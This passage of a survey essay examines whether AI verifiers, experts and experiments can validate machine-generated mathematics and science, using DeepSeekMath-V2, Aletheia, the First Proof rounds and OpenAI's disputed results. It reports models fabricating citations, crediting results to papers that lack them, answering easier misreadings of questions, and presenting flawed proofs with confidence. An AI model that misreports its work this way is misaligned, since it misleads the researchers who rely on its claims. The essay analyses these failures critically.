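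If the verifier never notices a mistake, increasing the number of analyses from sixteen to sixteen thousand won't catch it. The proof then gets the label 1, and the next verifier is trained on it to treat such an argument as correct.

In the last two rounds of training, automatic labelling replaced human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgment in quality checks, but they don't give the rate of agreement, which would be the most useful number in the paper for deciding how far to trust the method.

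Human judgment therefore enters mostly near the beginning. Experts scored the first proofs, graded the first analyses, reviewed suspected problems in the middle rounds, and graded contest solutions at the end. Each round's generator started from that round's verifier, and from the second round on, the new verifier started from a model that could both write and check proofs. The final system is a single model that does both, so its checking is self-evaluation, although people trained it to do this.

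### Contest results

For the hardest problems, DeepSeekMath-V2 starts with 64 proofs and writes 64 analyses of each. In each round, it takes the 64 proofs with the highest average scores and pairs each with eight of its analyses, preferably ones that found faults. It then writes a new version of the proof for every pair. The search ends after 16 rounds, or earlier if a proof passes all 64 analyses.

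Experts graded the best proof for each problem. The model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. At the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, it solved four of six and earned partial credit on a fifth. Both results are at gold-medal level. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, and the top human score was 90.

The pattern behind these scores is better evidence that models can judge reasoning than the medals are. The fully solved problems were those with a proof that passed all 64 analyses. On the others, the model typically identified real faults in its own work. So on two dozen contest problems, the model's verdicts agreed well with the experts'. The paper also reports that proofs improved over up to seven rounds of self-correction, but this is weaker evidence because the final verifier scored them.

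Later systems have surpassed these results. On the advanced part of IMO-ProofBench, a set of 30 problems like those at the International Mathematical Olympiad, DeepSeekMath-V2 was roughly competitive with the Google model that had won gold in July 2025, which scored 65.7%. By early 2026, Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia had reached 95.1%, again with human experts grading. A newer version of Google's underlying model also solved the one 2025 Olympiad problem that DeepSeekMath-V2 had not, although the problem had been public for six months.

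### Aletheia and the option to give up

*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes Aletheia, which runs on Gemini Deep Think, a mode of Google's Gemini model that explores several ideas in parallel. Aletheia works in ordinary language throughout. A generator proposes a solution and a verifier examines it. According to *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think* (Luong and Mirrokni, 2026), the verifier can approve the solution, send it to a reviser for small repairs, or reject it as critically flawed, in which case the generator starts again. A revised solution goes back to the verifier. If no solution has passed when the attempts run out, Aletheia reports that it has failed.

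Feng and colleagues found that the verifier often doesn't repeat the generator's mistakes, even though all three parts call the same base model. When they separated the finished solution from the reasoning that had produced it and prompted the model to examine the solution afresh, it recognized flaws that it had missed while writing. They suggest that the model may miss these flaws at first because training rewards it for guessing confidently, or because a long train of thought makes its conclusion seem better supported than it is.

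The arrangement doesn't depend on one company's model. Huang and Yang, in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, had already built a similar loop from prompts alone. According to Feng and colleagues, that loop brought models from three companies to gold-medal level on the 2025 Olympiad.

One of Aletheia's most useful abilities was giving up on a problem. On IMO-ProofBench Advanced, it answered 29 of the 30 problems, and those answers scored 98.3%. On a private set of PhD-level exercises, it answered fewer than 60% of the problems, but more than 82% of those answers were correct. A mathematician who has to read every answer may well prefer this to a system that always produces one.

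Research problems also exposed a kind of error that doesn't show up in contests. Without internet access, the underlying model invented papers to cite. Training it to use search made this much rarer, but it then tended to cite real papers for results they don't contain. In one answer, it attributed a "classical result" about prime factors to a 1976 paper by Galambos, which exists but doesn't contain the result. A judge that recognizes the title and finds the claim plausible could easily accept such a citation.

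### Seven hundred Erdős problems

Open problems are a much harsher test than contest problems, which have short solutions that somebody already knows. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report a test on open problems in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*. In the first days of December 2025, they ran Aletheia on all 700 problems then marked open in Thomas Bloom's database of questions posed by Paul Erdős. Mathematicians then examined the 212 answers that Aletheia's verifier passed.

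| Experts' judgment | Answers | Share of the 200 clear cases |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but not for the problem Erdős intended | 50 | 25% |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |
| Too ambiguous to grade | 12 | not counted |

Of the clear cases, 31.5% were technically correct, but only 6.5%, or 13, answered the real question. Five of those 13 answers were solutions Aletheia found in published work, and four were solutions it appears to have worked out for itself but that someone had found before. The other four seemed new, though two of them answered only part of a problem. One of the rediscovered solutions was to a problem that had appeared, in nearly identical form, in a 2012 selection test for China's Olympiad team.

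The 68.5% figure is not the verifier's error rate. Most of the 700 problems were probably too hard for the generator, so the verifier had very few correct answers to accept. If it never rejected a correct answer, then, leaving out the ambiguous cases, there were about 625 problems on which Aletheia had no correct answer. It submitted a wrong answer on 137 of these (22%) and rightly gave up on the rest. Aletheia could also make several attempts at each problem, so the chance of a wrong answer passing a single check was presumably lower than 22%. Most of the answers that passed were still wrong because hardly any of the proposed answers were correct.

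The human reviewers may also have rejected a few correct answers. Most of the mathematicians who did the first screening were not specialists in the relevant area, and Feng and colleagues say that they put speed ahead of precision at that stage.

The 50 answers to unintended questions are harder to explain away. When a problem's wording was ambiguous, Aletheia tended to choose the interpretation that was easiest to answer, even if no expert would have read the problem that way, and the verifier approved these interpretations. A judge that reads ordinary language should have an advantage in noticing when an answer doesn't match the question, but this one mostly missed the mismatches. A proof checker would not have caught them either.

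The verifier was still useful as a filter. It left people with 212 answers to read from 700 problems, and without it they might have had to read hundreds more wrong ones. But if a pipeline had added all 212 to its library, most of the additions would have been errors.

### Later results from the same approach

Two months later, the same team tested two newer versions of Aletheia, with different base models, on FirstProof (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026, *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*). FirstProof is a set of ten questions that had come up in mathematicians' own research and whose solutions were unpublished until the deadline. Both versions gave answers to the same six questions and none to the other four.

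A majority of the experts consulted judged the better answer to each of the six problems correct, though the vote on one was five to two. Choosing the better answer took expertise, and a pipeline working alone would not have had experts to help. Of all 12 answers, the experts' consensus counted nine as correct, including the disputed one. Two of the other three came from one version, which gave a critically flawed proof and an inadequate one. The third came from the other version, which interpreted a technical term in an outdated sense and so answered a different question.

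Nine out of 12 on FirstProof is far better than 63 out of 200 on the Erdős problems, and Feng and colleagues see it as a promising gain in accuracy. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the people who set the FirstProof questions knew the answers to all of them, whereas some of the Erdős problems may be too hard for anyone to solve. The experts counted an answer as correct if it was publishable after minor revisions, and some of them had ties to Google. Still, the FirstProof questions were at research level, the model had no human help while it worked, and both versions gave no answer on the four problems where they had found no good solution.

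The critically flawed proof shows how a mistake can survive several rounds of checking. It assumed that if a space has a certain kind of two-fold symmetry, then a number called its Euler characteristic must be even. That is true only under extra conditions, which the proof never established. Aletheia's verifier passed the argument. Gemini Deep Think then reviewed it under a prompt modelled on journal refereeing, called it fixable and revised it, but the experts still found the revised version critically flawed. The problem's official commentary had warned of this fallacy. The other version of Aletheia produced a correct proof for the same problem.

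By October 2026 other groups were using the approach on a much larger scale. *Bolzano* (Zámečník, Kripner and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source system in which several provers work in parallel and a verifier checks their work. Early on, mathematicians chose the problems and ran the system by hand, which produced eight results whose proofs experts checked. The system then ran on about 3,800 open problems from research papers, without guidance on individual problems, and solved about 200. Four of its answers settled questions raised in papers at STOC 2026, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, and the papers' authors confirmed them.

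### Judging as a skill of its own

DeepSeek's generator could not assess its own proofs until it was trained to, and Aletheia's base model caught more mistakes in a separate reading. This suggests that judging is partly a different skill from solving. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* by training copies of the same model in one skill and measuring both skills.

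Chen and colleagues used three small models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and about 17,000 mathematics problems with known answers. They trained one copy of each model in the usual way, rewarding it when its final answer was correct. They gave the other copy problems along with answers it had produced, and rewarded it only for correctly judging whether each answer was right. They showed it equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so that it could not succeed by always giving the same verdict, and left out problems that it never solved.

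The table shows average accuracy on six sets of problems, followed by accuracy in judging solutions written by a different model.

| Parameters | Solving: trained to solve | Solving: trained to judge | Judging: before training | Judging: trained to solve | Judging: trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
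| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Models trained only as judges solved problems about as well as models trained to solve them, and they wrote much less. The largest used about a quarter as many tokens (the word fragments in which language models write) as its counterpart. Chen and colleagues think the models trained as judges had learned to notice when they were going wrong. In a further test that supports this, they gave both kinds of model partly finished solutions with mistakes planted in them, and the models trained as judges recovered more often.

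Training models to solve problems did not reliably improve their judging. The smallest model barely changed, and the middle one got worse. But training the largest model to solve raised its judging accuracy by 4.4 points, almost as much as the 5.0 points it gained from training to judge, which weakens the main finding. With only three model sizes, it isn't clear whether the asymmetry fades as models grow or whether this is one odd result.

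Alternating between the two kinds of training brought the largest model to 40.3%, a modest gain over the 38.9% it reached when trained only in solving. Mixing both goals into every training step brought it to only 37.2%, so the schedule seems to matter.

Training the smallest model as a judge also helped it choose among its own answers. Before training, adding its verdicts to a majority vote changed accuracy little on most sets of problems and cut it from 14.3% to 10.7% on one. After training, adding the verdicts no longer lowered accuracy and raised it slightly on two sets, from 55.2% to 56.4% and from 25.8% to 27.2%.

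The experiment supports less than its title suggests in one respect, because the models judged their own answers but an answer key decided whether each judgment earned a reward. This is external feedback, unlike a reward for agreeing with the model's own most frequent answer. The problems also had short final answers, so the judges learned to recognize wrong answers, which is easier than finding a gap in a long proof.

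### Why its supporters expect fewer errors

None of these researchers thinks the problem is solved. Shao and colleagues say that the hardest Olympiad problems remain difficult for their model, and they accept that a proof assistant gives a guarantee their verifier cannot. Feng and colleagues write that even with its verifier, Aletheia is "still highly prone to errors compared to humans", and that it made no progress alone on most of the research problems they tried. Chen and colleagues start from the premise that even the strongest models often cannot tell whether their own answers are right, as earlier tests of untrained self-evaluation also suggested.

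People who hold this view expect judges to improve, partly because the base models keep improving. The version of Aletheia that attempted the Erdős problems used a considerably weaker model than the one available a month later. Developers can also choose how strict to make a judge. Running more analyses gives it more chances to find a mistake, and letting an agent give up means it answers fewer questions but gets a higher share of them right. The most ambitious reason is DeepSeek's training loop, in which a better generator makes subtler mistakes, repeated verification finds and labels some of them, and the next verifier learns from those labels. If this continues to work, the verifier will keep up with the generator without needing more experts.

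Repeated checking by the same model works much better for mistakes that it catches some of the time than for mistakes it always misses. Sixty-four analyses by one model lack the variety of sixty-four referees, who trained in different places and have different blind spots. A judge from another model family might miss different things, but it may have learned from much the same text. DeepSeek's contest results suggest that consistent blind spots are uncommon in Olympiad proofs. In research mathematics, the false citations and convenient misreadings that got past Aletheia's verifier look like systematic errors, and running the same verifier again is a poor way to find them.

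New labels from outside the model are a more promising remedy, because they can mark an argument as wrong even when every copy of the judge would accept it. *LeanPRM* (2026), for example, uses Lean to ground the training of a verifier for proofs written in ordinary language. A judge trained this way could still make mistakes, but its training labels would come from a sound checker, and it could apply what it learned to arguments that nobody has formalized.

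## The view that outside experts and experiments must decide

People who hold the third view argue that a claim doesn't count as knowledge until someone or something outside the pipeline has tested it against what the pipeline's own checkers lack. A proof kernel receives a formal statement and a proof. A trained judge receives a problem and an argument, and perhaps a search engine. Neither has access to the intentions of the person who posed the problem, everything that other people have already proved, or the physical materials for an experiment, such as yeast.

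Suppose a pipeline claims that yeast without a certain gene cannot grow unless it is fed a particular nutrient. Somebody has to remove the gene and see whether the yeast grows without the nutrient, even if the claim fits every paper the model has read and a hundred copies of the model agree on it. Whether a claim is new also depends on facts outside the pipeline, because other people may have had the same idea and described it in different words. The meaning of a question depends on what the people asking it wanted to know. Aletheia's verifier accepted 50 answers that were correct but addressed questions Erdős had not intended, and mathematicians had to point out the mismatch.

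Outside specialists are also more independent than a pipeline's developers, who choose its checker, tune the generator against it and decide which results to announce. They have different training, usually have no stake in the result, and can keep raising objections long after it is announced.

### First Proof and the attempt that looked right

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians released ten research questions and invited anyone to try AI systems on them (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof*). Each question had come up naturally in the work of one of the mathematicians, who had proved the answer in roughly five pages or less without putting the proof online. A model could therefore search the web freely without finding the solution, at least in principle. The team posted its answers in encrypted form and released them about a week after the questions. It set no formal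 grading scheme, because correct proofs can differ and only an expert can judge them.

The team also tried the questions on the best public models of the time. Howlett (2026), in *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, reported that the models could produce confident proofs for all ten, but only those for the ninth and tenth were correct. A nearly identical proof of the ninth already existed.

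The authors' comments on the failures show how knowing why a question was asked can help someone spot problems in an answer. The third question asked for a random process that settles into a given distribution, and ruled out building the process from the formula for that distribution. The models often used a standard recipe that does this, or switched to a related problem that was already solved. On the first question, a model cited a note on the author's homepage as a detailed proof, but the note contained only a very short sketch.

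OpenAI published attempts at all ten questions on 14 February, hours after the answers came out. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said six had a high chance of being correct. Six days later, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) put the number at at least five. The company initially thought its attempt at the second question was probably right, but the official commentary and analysis by other mathematicians persuaded it otherwise.

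The second question is whether one mathematical object, W, works for every member of a large family. In some of the team's trials, public models chose a different W for each member, which is a much easier problem with a well-known solution. In the best trial, ChatGPT 5.2 Pro found a suitable W, but the rest of its proof relied on an object that cannot exist. OpenAI did not say in its announcement where its own attempt went wrong.

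People at OpenAI helped produce the ten attempts. They sometimes suggested strategies that had looked promising earlier, asked the model to expand steps after experts had commented, and passed proofs between the model and ChatGPT for verification. For some problems they chose the best of several attempts. This process still produced a wrong proof that was judged favourably. The person who had solved the problem and specialists with time to read the argument corrected that verdict. This is evidence for outside review, but it also suggests that a quick expert opinion isn't very reliable.

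### What the referees found in later rounds

For the next round, the organisers ran the AI systems themselves, so that nobody could help the systems. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, describe a process much like journal review. Four systems had 24 hours to answer ten new questions. The organisers replaced the systems' names with animal names, and two or three specialists read each of the 39 solutions. A solution passed if the editors judged it essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions.

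For seven of the ten questions, at least one system gave a passing answer. The best system, ProofCouncil, solved six (Castelvecchi, 2026, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*). ProofCouncil is a harness, meaning software that calls existing models many times and has them check one another's work. One of its six solutions, on an equation with random noise, used a different approach from the human proof and impressed the referees.

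The failures tended to be in the hard parts. Referees repeatedly found proofs that gave routine steps in meticulous detail but justified the most difficult step by appealing to "standard arguments" or citing a paper that didn't contain the claimed result. On the fourth question, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem that was essentially the statement it had been asked to prove, and attributed it to an earlier paper by the question's author, Larry Guth, but that paper contains no such theorem. On the fifth, the same model cited a real result but claimed that it held everywhere, when it holds only almost everywhere, which allows exceptions on a set of size zero. This hid the problem's central difficulty, and the editors remarked that a non-expert would have trouble finding the error.

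Not every failed answer was misleading. Several submissions said openly that they were only partial solutions, and the referees agreed.

In October 2026, First Proof (2026) announced the results of its third round. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. Wrong answers could receive negative scores, so a system could score higher by leaving a question blank than by answering it incorrectly.

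| Round | Longest human proof | Who ran the systems | Who judged the answers | Best system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | about 5 pages | anyone who took part | informal discussion | no official count |
| June 2026 | 8 pages | the organisers | 30 referees | 6 of 10 |
| October 2026 | 12 pages | the organisers | 30 referees | 9 of 10 |

A newer version of ProofCouncil solved nine questions, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven without a harness. Every question was solved by at least one system. *From Solvers to Research* points out that the rounds should not be pooled into one success rate, because both the questions and the scoring changed.

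The other three systems solved four, three and none. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) notes that Siege, the Anthropic entry that solved three, declined to answer five questions. Three of the five answers it gave were therefore correct. Humanize, which solved none, runs on a model that anyone can download. The referees found major errors in all its answers.

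These results make the need for outside referees look less urgent than it did in February, but only for checking correctness. ProofCouncil is a pipeline in which models check models, so supporters of trained judges can fairly count its nine correct answers in their favour, though with a little caution. The organisers chose only questions that a person had already solved, so the referees knew that a short proof existed and what one looked like, which nobody can know when a pipeline works on an open problem.

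Attribution was still poor. The referees judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions, so at least three of its seven correct solutions did not properly credit the work they relied on. ProofCouncil did better, with adequate citations in seven of its ten solutions.

### Solutions that somebody had already found

In October 2025, OpenAI claimed that its model had solved ten open problems from Thomas Bloom's list of Erdős problems. According to *The redemption proof*, an account written after a later success, Bloom pointed out within days that the model had found solutions already in print. The executive who had posted the claim deleted it.

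The word "open" caused much of the confusion. On Bloom's site, it means only that Bloom, though well informed, doesn't know of a paper that solves the problem. The model had usefully found papers that Bloom had missed, but somebody then took the label to mean that no solution existed. Outside expertise therefore produced the misleading label and also corrected it.

Seven months later, an unreleased OpenAI model produced a counterexample to Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine mathematicians worked through it, and this time Bloom co-authored a paper verifying the result.

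Better testing doesn't settle whether a result is new. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom present a benchmark in which AI systems must settle open Erdős problems with proofs that Lean accepts. They list four weaknesses that Terence Tao identified in announcements of AI results: companies report successes but not failures, often leave out the cost, don't say how much people helped, and leave it unclear how much of a solution was already in the literature. A controlled benchmark can address the first three, but Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that theirs doesn't address the fourth. They add that overlap with the literature ranges from copying a known solution to recombining known techniques in a way that would count as legitimate research.

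The tenth question in the first round of First Proof shows how hard such overlap can be to see. The best AI answer was correct, and its method was faster than that of Tammy Kolda, who wrote the question. It used an idea that Kolda had not thought of but that seemed obvious afterwards. A search for the right technical phrase then turned up a paper, not cited in the AI answer, that already contained the main idea.

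### The dispute over OpenAI's ten results

At the start of August 2026, OpenAI announced ten advances on well-known open problems. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an internal version of Astra found the arguments. People prepared the manuscripts with the same model, which then formalized each argument in Lean.

Within days, mathematicians complained about two of the ten results, as Howlett reported in *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*. One of the two improves the best upper bound on how tightly balls can be packed in spaces of very high dimension. Steven Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, said the proof hinges on an argument from a 2016 paper by Miller and a collaborator, and that OpenAI's paper presented the argument as its own. Miller called this effectively plagiarism and said it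 pointed to research misconduct.

The other result shows that some groups are not "sofic", meaning roughly that simpler finite structures cannot approximate them well. Francesco Fournier-Facio of the University of Cambridge and some colleagues found that its key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Fournier-Facio was less severe than Miller, and thought that OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to give credit in the paper. The complaint was mainly about OpenAI's original announcement, which had said that none of the ten problems had seen progress on the main result for at least a decade. The two earlier papers were evidence against this. Andreas Thom, a co-author of both, still called the new argument "creative and at the same time elementary".

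OpenAI responded by changing the sentence about the lack of progress. In the revised announcement, it takes responsibility for the correctness of the manuscripts and the formal proofs, and says that the model generated the mathematical arguments. Its remarks on attribution address a different question, arguing that it would be misleading for people to claim authorship of a proof that an AI system produced. OpenAI also invites mathematicians to place the results in context, which is roughly what Miller and Fournier-Facio were doing.

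The Lean proofs had no bearing on this dispute, because someone could accept that the theorems were true and still object that part of the credit belonged elsewhere. A similar problem had come up at First Proof two months earlier. Several AI solutions to one question closely followed a recent paper by Richard Schwartz, who wrote the question. They reused the paper's terms and even its letters for labelling figures, and none properly credited it. The referees still accepted three of these solutions as mathematically correct, but noted that a journal would probably have rejected one of them at once if a person had submitted it.

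Failing to credit earlier work does little harm if a pipeline only needs true lemmas to build on, but it matters a great deal if the pipeline reports discoveries or uses a count of "new" theorems to decide which methods work.

### Is a Lean verdict an appeal to authority?

Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician at the Université du Québec à Montréal, extends the argument in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), an essay on the blog Proofs and Prompts. OpenAI had released 722 manuscripts in October, many with Lean files. Friedman objected that people were treating the problems as solved that same day, before mathematicians could study the manuscripts.

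Friedman believes claims that Lean has verified, but describes this belief as "basically an appeal to authority". The essay's model is Descartes, who tried to accept nothing that could still be doubted. By that standard, mathematicians know a theorem only once they have worked through the argument and convinced themselves. Friedman also draws on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who sees a proof as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic who accepts nothing until forced to. Friedman values Lean for mechanizing the sceptic, but thinks a certificate at the end is a poor substitute for people doing the doubting themselves, partly because doubting is how they improve their intuitions.

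One difficulty is that very little mathematics meets this standard for any one person. *Proof in the Time of Machines* (Granville, 2023) describes working mathematicians as relying on a body of results that they "assume and hope is correct (or at least correctable)". Believing a published theorem without reading its proof is an appeal to the authority of a referee, who may have been tired or in a hurry. Lean's authority is unusually open, because anyone can rerun the same file or check it with a second kernel that somebody else wrote, whereas a referee's reading can't be repeated.

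So I would not read Friedman's argument as a reason to doubt Lean's verdicts, and Friedman doesn't offer it as one.

This view bears more on what a proof certificate leaves out. Tao, quoted in a Lean community discussion (2025), makes the related point that machine-generated proofs may pass every test "yet lack the penumbra of additional insight" that human work produces along the way. A pipeline can build on a theorem that nobody understands, but a certificate is not enough for mathematicians who want to know why the theorem is true or what to ask next.

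### What experiments can settle

The case for external feedback is stronger outside mathematics, because there is usually no proof to check. King observes that nature may be hard to understand and measurements may be noisy, but the physical world is not trying to deceive anyone. Flattery and fluent writing also cannot change the result of an experiment on yeast.

The kinds of feedback differ in strength. A pipeline can rerun an analysis on the same data, which catches coding mistakes but not bad data. It can test a prediction on data it has not used. It can carry out a new experiment, as Adam did with yeast genes and its successor, Eve, did with possible drugs. Another laboratory can also repeat the work independently, which may expose faults in the first laboratory's equipment or methods.

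Even a physical experiment isn't a sound checker, because assays give false positives and somebody has to interpret the measurements. Ding and colleagues cite A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that reported making dozens of new inorganic compounds. Critics later questioned how it had identified what it made. Although the lab had physical samples, its claim about their structure depended on the analysis.

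Leaving the interpretation to a language model can be worse. Ding and colleagues also mention ChemCrow, a chemistry system built on GPT-4. Its developers found that GPT-4 could not reliably distinguish correct results from flawed ones when it graded them.

### How accurate two hypothesis-generating systems were

Kosmos, a system from Edison Scientific, takes a dataset and a research goal and alternates between analyzing data and reading papers for up to 12 hours. It then writes a report in which every statement cites code or a publication. In *Kosmos* (2025), Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues had independent scientists check 102 statements from the system's reports. The scientists judged 79.4% of them accurate, but the rate varied considerably with the type of statement.

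| Type of statement | Accurate | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Results of data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Claims about the literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis and interpretation | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |

The statements that combine evidence into a new conclusion were the least reliable, though they would be the most useful for a pipeline to build on. If 58% of them are right and the errors are independent, the chance that both statements in a chain of two are right is about one in three. But there were only 19 such statements, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to four-fifths.

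Google's AI co-scientist puts more weight on ranking. Several agents generate biomedical hypotheses, debate them and compare them in pairs. Each hypothesis gets an Elo rating, which rises with wins and falls with losses, as in chess. In *Towards an AI co-scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) tested whether these ratings track correctness, using difficult science questions with known answers. Answers with higher ratings were right more often, so the ratings are informative. But even on these settled questions, the top-rated answer was right only 78.4% of the time.

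There is less laboratory evidence on the ranking. In one test, the co-scientist had to explain how certain virus-like pieces of DNA spread between many species of bacteria. José Penadés's group at Imperial College London had already answered this question by experiment but had not yet published the answer. The system's top-ranked hypothesis, that these pieces of DNA pick up tails from different viruses, matched the group's finding. The system had a head start because its input included an earlier paper by the group about these elements taking viral tails. In another test, on liver scarring, it proposed three kinds of drug target, and drugs aimed at two of them reduced scarring in laboratory-grown liver tissue.

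These results are encouraging, but they come from a few selected cases. To measure how well the systems rank hypotheses, a laboratory would have to test low-ranked hypotheses alongside high-ranked ones without knowing which were which, and neither experiment did that. All these figures also come from 2025 versions of the two systems, so current versions may well do better.

### More output than anyone can check

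In a 2026 survey, Ding and colleagues examined how much evidence 24 working research agents provide for an outsider to check. Most of the systems are for computational research, where checking ought to be comparatively easy. While 83% of the systems release their code, only 38% release the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run, and only 38% report any method for checking whether a result is new.

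Nine of the systems run in a closed loop, using the outcome of one experiment to choose the next. In seven of these, the check within the loop is only a mechanical rerun. The developers of the eighth claim more, but it has no external check. The ninth, the only one with outside validation, is older than today's language-model agents. Ding and colleagues caution that the rates are approximate because the people coding the systems agreed less often about novelty and autonomy than about released files. Overall, developers have automated the writing of research papers much faster than they have made the papers' claims checkable.

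### Slow, few and fallible

The obvious objection is that experts cannot keep up. In First Proof's second round, 30 referees met for two days to grade 39 solutions of at most 12 pages each, or about a day and a half of expert time per solution. At that rate, OpenAI's 722 manuscripts from October would take more than 1,100 days of expert time. Even for ten questions, the organisers needed several rounds of invitations to find enough referees.

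Experts also disagree. First Proof's referees debated whether to reject one solution with a major gap or allow major revisions, and specialists split over one of Aletheia's answers. Experts also miss mistakes in published papers. *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (Castillo-Ramirez, 2026) reports on a mathematician's use of AI to check a few dozen published papers in areas of personal interest. The AI flagged mistakes in five papers, and all five had real mistakes, including some theorems that had counterexamples as stated.

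One of the five was a 2023 paper by Castillo-Ramirez and a former student, Ramón Ruiz-Medina. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol found that the proof of one theorem described certain maps incorrectly, though the theorem still seemed to hold. Ruiz-Medina had noticed the same mistake a few months earlier, but it was still in the published paper. Castillo-Ramirez says that specialists often know about an error that remains in a published paper, so a newcomer, or a pipeline that reads the literature, has no way of finding out.

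This is a small, informal sample, and Castillo-Ramirez doesn't know how many errors the AI missed in the other papers. Still, five real errors in a few dozen papers suggest that human review is a poor standard of certainty. Castillo-Ramirez proposes that journals run an AI check on submissions and have referees examine any concrete objections. This would use experts' time better, because checking every proof in a paper can take weeks, while checking a specific objection, such as a claim that a lemma fails for n = 2, may take a few minutes. The experts would still decide, but on far fewer questions. A paper that drew no objections would still need a referee, because the AI can miss errors.

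## Can models tell correct reasoning from incorrect reasoning?

Castillo-Ramirez proposes an AI check on journal submissions. Such a check is useful only if the AI objects to wrong proofs more often than to right ones. Likewise, in any pipeline where a model judges claims, the judge has to accept right answers more often than wrong ones, though it doesn't have to be perfect. It has to do this on the mistakes that the pipeline's own generator makes.

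### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, proposed a measure of how much a checker adds, which they call the generation-verification gap. It is the accuracy of the generator's answers after the checker has filtered them, minus their accuracy before:

gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f).

Here f is the generator, g is the checker and J is average accuracy on a task. The checker gives each answer a score, û_g, and the function w turns the score into a weight. In the simplest case the weight is 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one, so f[w(û_g)] means the answers that g accepts. In self-evaluation, f and g are the same model.

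Suppose a model writes 100 answers to a problem and 40 are right. If a checker accepts 36 of the right answers and 18 of the 60 wrong ones, 67% of the accepted answers are right, a gap of 27 percentage points over the original 40%. If a second checker accepts 36 of the right answers and 54 of the wrong ones, only 40% of the accepted answers are right, so the gap is zero. The second checker accepts 90% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones, so its verdict gives no information about which answers are right.

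Song and colleagues also divide the gap by the room for improvement, because a generator that is right 99% of the time can gain at most one percentage point. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) uses a simpler version, in which the checker picks one answer from several. The gap is then the accuracy of its picks minus the accuracy of a single answer.

A checker's usefulness depends more on the gap between how often it accepts right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones than on its overall accuracy. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* reports that language models are often less accurate at checking answers than at solving the same problems, in multiple-choice questions, programming and problems with several steps. Self-evaluation can still help such models. Suppose a model solves 90% of problems, and when checking its answers accepts 90% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones.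 Out of 100 answers it judges 85 correctly, which is worse than its solving. But it accepts 81 right answers and 6 wrong ones, so 93% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of three points. More worryingly, *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* also reports that models accept right answers more reliably than they reject wrong ones, and that they miss small errors in solutions that are otherwise correct. Giving the models explicit criteria for judging helped them check answers.

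### Easier in principle

For many problems, checking an answer takes far less work than finding one. Solving a large sudoku may require trying a huge number of combinations, but anyone can check a finished grid by reading each row, column and box once. Mathematicians believe this is true of a large class of problems, and people often cite it as a reason to expect models to be good judges.

But this argument is about the least work that any method needs, and a given model may not use the best method or carry it out reliably. Song and colleagues tested this with 288 four-by-four sudoku puzzles. The largest Qwen-2 model, with 72 billion parameters, solved 8.8% of them, and about 26% of the answers it accepted were right. For the three smaller models, the gap between these two percentages was practically zero. Yet many medium-sized models had a positive gap on school mathematics, where checking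 is not obviously so much easier than solving. Song and colleagues suggest that the models' training text contained many examples of people checking mathematics but very few of people checking sudoku.

For some questions, checking an answer is no easier than producing one, even in principle. To check who wrote a song, for example, a model has to know who wrote it, and if it knew, it would probably have answered correctly in the first place. On 3,610 trivia questions, the gap was below one point for every Qwen-2 model, including one that answered 41% of the questions correctly.

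Matrix multiplication falls in between. Checking a product by redoing the multiplication takes as much work as computing it. A well-known shortcut, Freivalds' algorithm, takes less work because it only multiplies both sides of the equation by a random vector and compares the results. So whether checking is easier than solving can depend on whether the model uses this shortcut.

### GPT-4 as its own critic

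The best-known negative results come from 2023 and early 2024. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) asked models to answer a question, review the answer and then answer again. On a sample of 200 school word problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. It rose to 97.5% when the researchers used an answer key to stop the model once its answer was right. Earlier papers had reported gains from self-correction, and Huang and colleagues traced some of them to this kind of help. The answer key keeps the model from replacing a right answer with a wrong one, so the model doesn't have to make that judgment itself, as the test intended.

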